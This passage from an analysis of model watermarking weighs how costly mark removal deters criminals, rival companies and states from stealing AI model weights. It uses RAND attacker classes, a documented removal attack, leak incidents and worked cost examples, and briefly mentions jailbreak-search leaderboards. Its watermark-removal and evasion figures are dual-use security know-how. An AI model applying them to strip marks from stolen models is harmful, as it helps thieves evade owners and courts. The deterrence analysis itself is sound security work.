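If every attack fails, a tester can still estimate a lower limit on the cost of removal, but only for one way of searching. Suppose a tester draws 40 attack settings at random and all of them fail. With 95% confidence, fewer than 7.2% of such settings work, since 0.928⁴⁰ is about 0.05. A thief who searches in the same way should therefore expect to need at least 14 attempts, or about $1,500 if each costs $110. A thief who chooses the settings intelligently may need only one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives lower limits of this kind for models on which random search found no jailbreak, but on the models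 that did fail, experts found roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search.

Establishing a lower limit on R requires a proof that specifies which attacks it covers. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee against one training procedure from a guarantee against every attack in a family. Its definition counts only the training updates made after any preparation of the model, so a claim about compute must separately report the compute used for preparation. For watermarks, preparation could include renumbering units, which can defeat some tests on its own.

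### One attack on the form

The attack by Lukas and colleagues on the ImageNet model with Jia's mark is among the best documented. The attacker made a copy by training a public model on the marked model's answers.

| Field | Published figures |
|---|---|
| Compute | FLOP: **blank**. Time: 23 hours on one Tesla P100 processor, or 23% of training |
| Data | Up to 1.28 million images from the owner's own training set, without labels; at least 500,000 needed. A public Google model trained on other photographs |
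| Capability loss | 3 points of overall accuracy. Accuracy by class: **blank** |
| Detection | Before: **blank**. After: below a threshold of about 16 matches in 100, at an estimated false-positive rate of 5% |
| Knowledge | The scheme and the network's design, but not the owner's settings or secret inputs |
| Search | **Blank** |
| Reuse | **Blank** |
| Money | About $10 of computing at $0.43 an hour, against $43 for training. Labour and date of the price: **blank** |

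Reporting the search for attack settings could change the conclusion about whether removal takes less time than training. Lukas and colleagues tried various settings for the attacks and the marks, and assumed that both sides could see all the results before choosing. A real thief would have to choose without seeing them. If the thief needed five attempts at 23 hours each, removal would take 115 hours, compared with 100 hours for training. The ratio of removal time to training time would rise from 0.23 to 1.15, unless training the original had also taken several attempts. The next thief could copy the published settings and need only one attempt, which would return the ratio to 0.23.

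Some of the blanks would be easy to fill, because Lukas and colleagues released their code and full results. Rerunning the attack with a program that counts operations would supply the missing FLOP figure for about $10.

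## Which thieves does the standard deter?

A high removal cost matters only to a thief who has a reason to remove the mark. A company that wants to sell access to a stolen model has a strong reason, because the owner can query its service to check for the mark and a court can seize its assets. An intelligence service that runs the model in secret has almost no reason to remove it.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

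*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five classes of operations that might steal a model.

| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
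| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The budgets are a rough guide to T, the cost of getting hold of the weights. They may be too high for states, because an agency that has already found a way into a widely used program can use it again for little extra money. RAND also listed 38 ways of attacking a developer and judged eight probably infeasible for hobbyists, criminals and industrial spies but feasible for states.

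RAND still uses these definitions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them unchanged to the theft of research know-how. But the lower classes overlap more than they did in 2024. Another RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that the AI agents of April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Earlier AI tools had given the participants in a RAND study no statistically significant help.

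The classes describe how well somebody can steal, but deterrence also depends on what the thief does with the model afterwards. Three groups are more useful here: hobbyists and criminals, companies, and states. An insider can serve any of them, since a disgruntled employee may post the weights online, sell them to a competitor or hand them to a foreign agency.

### Thefts so far

By 2024, RAND counted one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites Meta's Llama, which leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024. From then until early December 2026, no frontier developer seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights.

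The nearest case is a break-in at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a breach in early October exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the data included a few customers' unfinished model weights. Investigators attributed the attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

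The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none took place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that the incentive to steal is also growing, because frontier models are becoming more powerful and more expensive to develop. The paper studies adversaries who try to sneak the weights out of a data centre. Compression helps them because a smaller file takes less time to send.

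### Hobbyists and criminals

A hobbyist or small criminal could never train a frontier model, so the gain from stealing one depends entirely on what it is worth to them. It is usually worth only a little more to them than a free open-weight model.

Criminals also have an easier way to get a closed model's answers than stealing its weights. Hackers steal a company's login for a model service and resell the access, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. The victim pays for the chips as well as the model, whereas someone who steals weights has to find chips to run them on. In April, Fortune (2026) described a group that had reportedly been using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic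 said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

Suppose a criminal downloads a leaked frontier model, so T is zero, and sells access to it. The model brings in $50,000 more than an open-weight model would. The criminal considers the likely punishment, mostly prison, as bad as losing $500,000. The chance of being punished is 5% with the mark and 1% without it. Stripping the mark would lower the model's quality and reduce sales by $5,000.

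If the criminal leaves the mark in, the expected cost is 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000 and the expected profit is $25,000. If somebody has published a removal method that costs $1,000 to run, stripping the mark costs $1,000 + $5,000 + $5,000 = $11,000, and the expected profit rises to $39,000.

Raising the removal cost R from $1,000 to the full cost of retraining would bring the profit back down to $25,000, but it wouldn't stop the criminal. A 10% chance of punishment would stop the criminal if removal cost at least $40,000, about 0.004% of the $920 million it costs to build an equal model in the middle case. The owner would do better to search for illicit services than to pay for a much stronger mark. But a mark that anyone can remove for $1,000 with a published method is too weak to deter the criminal, even with a 10% chance of punishment.

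A hobbyist who runs the model at home has no reason to remove the watermark, because the owner cannot test that copy. Hackers who demand a ransom for not publishing the weights have a reason to keep it, because they want the owner to recognise the file.

Miqu is the best-known leak of a watermarked model. In January 2024, somebody posted the language model on the forum 4chan. In most early tests it performed at least as well as Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French developer Mistral, and on one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Users suspected that it came from Mistral. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2.

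The watermark didn't prevent the leak, and Mensch didn't say whether it helped identify the customer. Someone who posts the file for free would hardly worry about a mark that identifies only Mistral, but might worry about a different mark in each customer's copy, because it would identify their employer.

### Companies

Removal cost matters most when the thief is a rival developer. A rival could train an equal model itself, so it can compare the cost of removing the mark with the cost of training. It normally has to sell the model, which lets the owner query it, and it has assets, customers and staff to lose. It can use published removal methods and can also afford to develop its own.

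Take the company that would save $1,050 million by stealing a model instead of training one. Industrial spies get the weights for $1 million, the most that RAND allows for such an operation. The penalty is $2,760 million, the highest award based on avoided development costs in the earlier example. The chance of having to pay it is 50% with the mark and 10% without it, because former employees and access logs can still give the company away. Stripping the mark makes the model worth $20 million less. In millions of dollars, the company's costs are

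leaving the mark in: 1 + 0.5 × 2,760 = 1,381,

stripping it: 1 + R + 20 + 0.1 × 2,760 = R + 297.

The company would lose money if it left the mark in. If removal is cheap, stripping it costs about $297 million and the company makes a profit of about $750 million. Stripping stops being profitable when R reaches $753 million, or 82% of the $920 million it takes to build an equal model, so this owner needs a mark close to the retraining standard.

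Two companies could split the cost of removal by sharing one stripped copy. At R = $753 million, each would pay about $377 million for removal and profit from the theft. At the full retraining standard, each would pay $460 million for removal and $297 million for everything else, or $757 million in total. Training one unmarked model together would cost each company $460 million plus $130 million from the delay, or $590 million in total, so stealing is the worse choice even for companies that cooperate.

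The result depends on the courts and on the company's alternatives. If a court awarded $390 million based on lost profits, the company could leave the mark in at a total cost of $196 million. If the company could wait six months for an equal open-weight model, the theft would be worth only $160 million. That is less than the $276 million cost of the 10% risk that remains after stripping, so even a mark that cost nothing to remove would be enough to deter the company.

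A company could also steal the methods instead of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that research know-how is hard to contain because it can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. With those methods, the company could skip most of the experiments. It could then build a model with no mark for about $340 million, which covers the final run of $260 million and another 30% for staff and data.

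The Llama3-V case, which Xu and colleagues include in their survey, shows how quickly the public can expose a copy. In May 2024, two Stanford students and a collaborator released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said that training it had cost less than $500. Within days, other developers noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Llama3-V's code had the same structure, with some names changed.

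The more telling evidence was Llama3-V's unusual ability to read the characters on ancient Chinese bamboo strips, with mistakes similar to MiniCPM's. The MiniCPM team had scanned and labelled those characters itself and had not published the data. The two students apologised, and the model disappeared from public sites.

The team hadn't intended the skill to identify copies, so it was a natural fingerprint rather than a watermark, but it worked much like a trigger set. Anyone could download MiniCPM, so the complaint was about credit rather than theft. The main penalty was public embarrassment, which was enough to end the project within about a week. A company that depends on its reputation might fear such an episode more than a lawsuit that takes years, but one with loyal customers and no local competitors might not.

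The origin of Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been much harder to settle. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

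The accusation concerns a model's answers, as does the September advisory on six Chinese companies that eSecurity Planet summarises in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A mark in Claude's weights couldn't settle the accusation, because a distilled model has its own weights. A developer of open-weight models that had copied the weights themselves would be reckless to publish the result, since the owner could download the file and compare it with the original.

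### States

Only some states could get an equal model without stealing one. According to figures RAND cites, North Korea reportedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That is less than the $920 million needed to build one model in the middle case, but many times the $10 million RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading agency.

For other states, chips may be harder to get than money. A country under export controls may be unable to buy, at any price, the 50,000 or so chips that a frontier training run needs. Who has these chips is also disputed. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official says Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagrees.

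A shortage of chips makes theft more tempting to a state, because it can't easily train an equal model. The shortage also makes the stolen model less useful, because the state needs chips to run it. Fifty thousand chips can serve an agency's analysts, but not a whole economy. Export controls may therefore reduce the value of stolen weights to a state more than any watermark can.

A government agency that steals a model can use every published method to remove the watermark and employ people to invent new ones. It seldom needs to, because the owner has little chance of testing a model that the agency uses on its own computers. No foreign court can fine the agency, though discovery may bring sanctions or diplomatic trouble.

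Suppose the model is worth $3,000 million to a state that can't get an equal one any other way. Stealing it costs $10 million. Being found out would cost the state $500 million, and the chance of this is 10% with the mark and 5% without it. Stripping the mark would also reduce the model's value by $20 million through lost capability. If the state leaves the mark in, its expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × 500 = $60 million and its expected gain is $2,940 million. It would pay at most 0.05 × 500 − 20 = $5 million to strip the mark, so it would steal the model and leave the mark in whether removal costs $6 million or $900 million.

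Only better security or much heavier retaliation could make this theft unprofitable. With the other figures unchanged, T would have to reach $2,950 million, almost three times RAND's budget for the most ambitious operations. But T includes the cost of failed attempts, so at $10 million per attempt it would reach that level if only about one attempt in 295 succeeded. A theft would still be possible, because RAND thinks the leading states can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year, and a state might not care about making a profit.

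### The groups compared

The table compares the three examples. The method in the cheap removal row costs $1,000 to run, and R is $920 million in the row for the retraining standard.

| | Criminal with a leaked copy | Rival company | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it train the model itself? | No | Yes | Sometimes, if it has the chips |
| Must it deploy the model where the owner can test it? | Only to sell access | Usually | No |
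| Can a penalty reach it? | If the police can find the person | Yes, through its assets and customers | Hardly |
| Can it get others' removal methods? | Yes, if they are public | Yes, and it can develop its own | Yes, and it can develop its own |
| Gain from the theft | $50,000 | $1,050 million | $3,000 million |
| Cost if the mark stays in | $25,000 | $1,381 million | $60 million |
| Cost of stripping, cheap removal | $11,000 | $297 million | $55 million |
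| Cost of stripping, retraining standard | Over $920 million | $1,217 million | $975 million |
| Does the retraining standard deter the theft? | No | Yes | No |

The dollar amounts are illustrative, and some answers in the last row would change more easily than others. Doubling the criminal's chance of punishment would change the first "no" to a "yes". A fine below about $2,100 million would change the company's answer from "yes" to "no", because leaving the mark in would then be profitable. The state's answer would change only if the expected cost of being found out rose about sixtyfold.

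### What a mark can do after a state has stolen the model

On these figures, watermarks are of little use against the most serious thefts. A state that wants a model for espionage or cyberattacks on other countries can ignore the mark, and so can a terrorist group that runs the model in private. Spending money to protect the weights would do more against these thieves than spending it to raise R from 10% to 100% of the retraining cost.

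The mark may still help the owner discover a theft. RAND notes that most of the advanced groups behind such intrusions go undetected for years. If a marked model turns up in another country, or on a server that investigators seize, it may be the first sign of a break-in. The owner can then look for the security gap before the thief takes the next model.

Giving each recipient a different mark can also narrow down where a stolen file came from. Suppose an owner gives the weights to 40 hosting companies and partners, each with a different random 64-bit mark, and names a source only if at least 52 bits match. The chance that any of the 39 innocent recipients' marks reaches 52 matches by accident is about 1 in 110,000. A match would identify whose copy was stolen but not who stole it, since a foreign agency may have taken it from the recipient.

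Two partners could average the weights of their copies. In a simple scheme like that of Uchida and colleagues, the bits on which their marks differ would become random, and the averaged file would match each partner's mark on about 48 bits. It would match an innocent partner's mark on about 32, so the owner would still have good reason to suspect both.

A mark is most useful when a state passes the stolen model to a company that sells abroad. Such a company can have foreign assets and customers, so it faces roughly the same costs as the rival in the table, except that it gets the weights for nothing. Using the model with its mark would cost it $1,380 million in expected penalties. The state could strip the mark once and give clean copies to all its companies, which would be cheap if removal cost $1,000. If the mark met the retraining standard, the state would do better to train an unmarked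 model and give them that, provided it had enough chips. A strong mark could therefore help keep stolen weights out of foreign markets. It would do much less to deter a company that sells only at home, where the courts may refuse to act on the owner's evidence.
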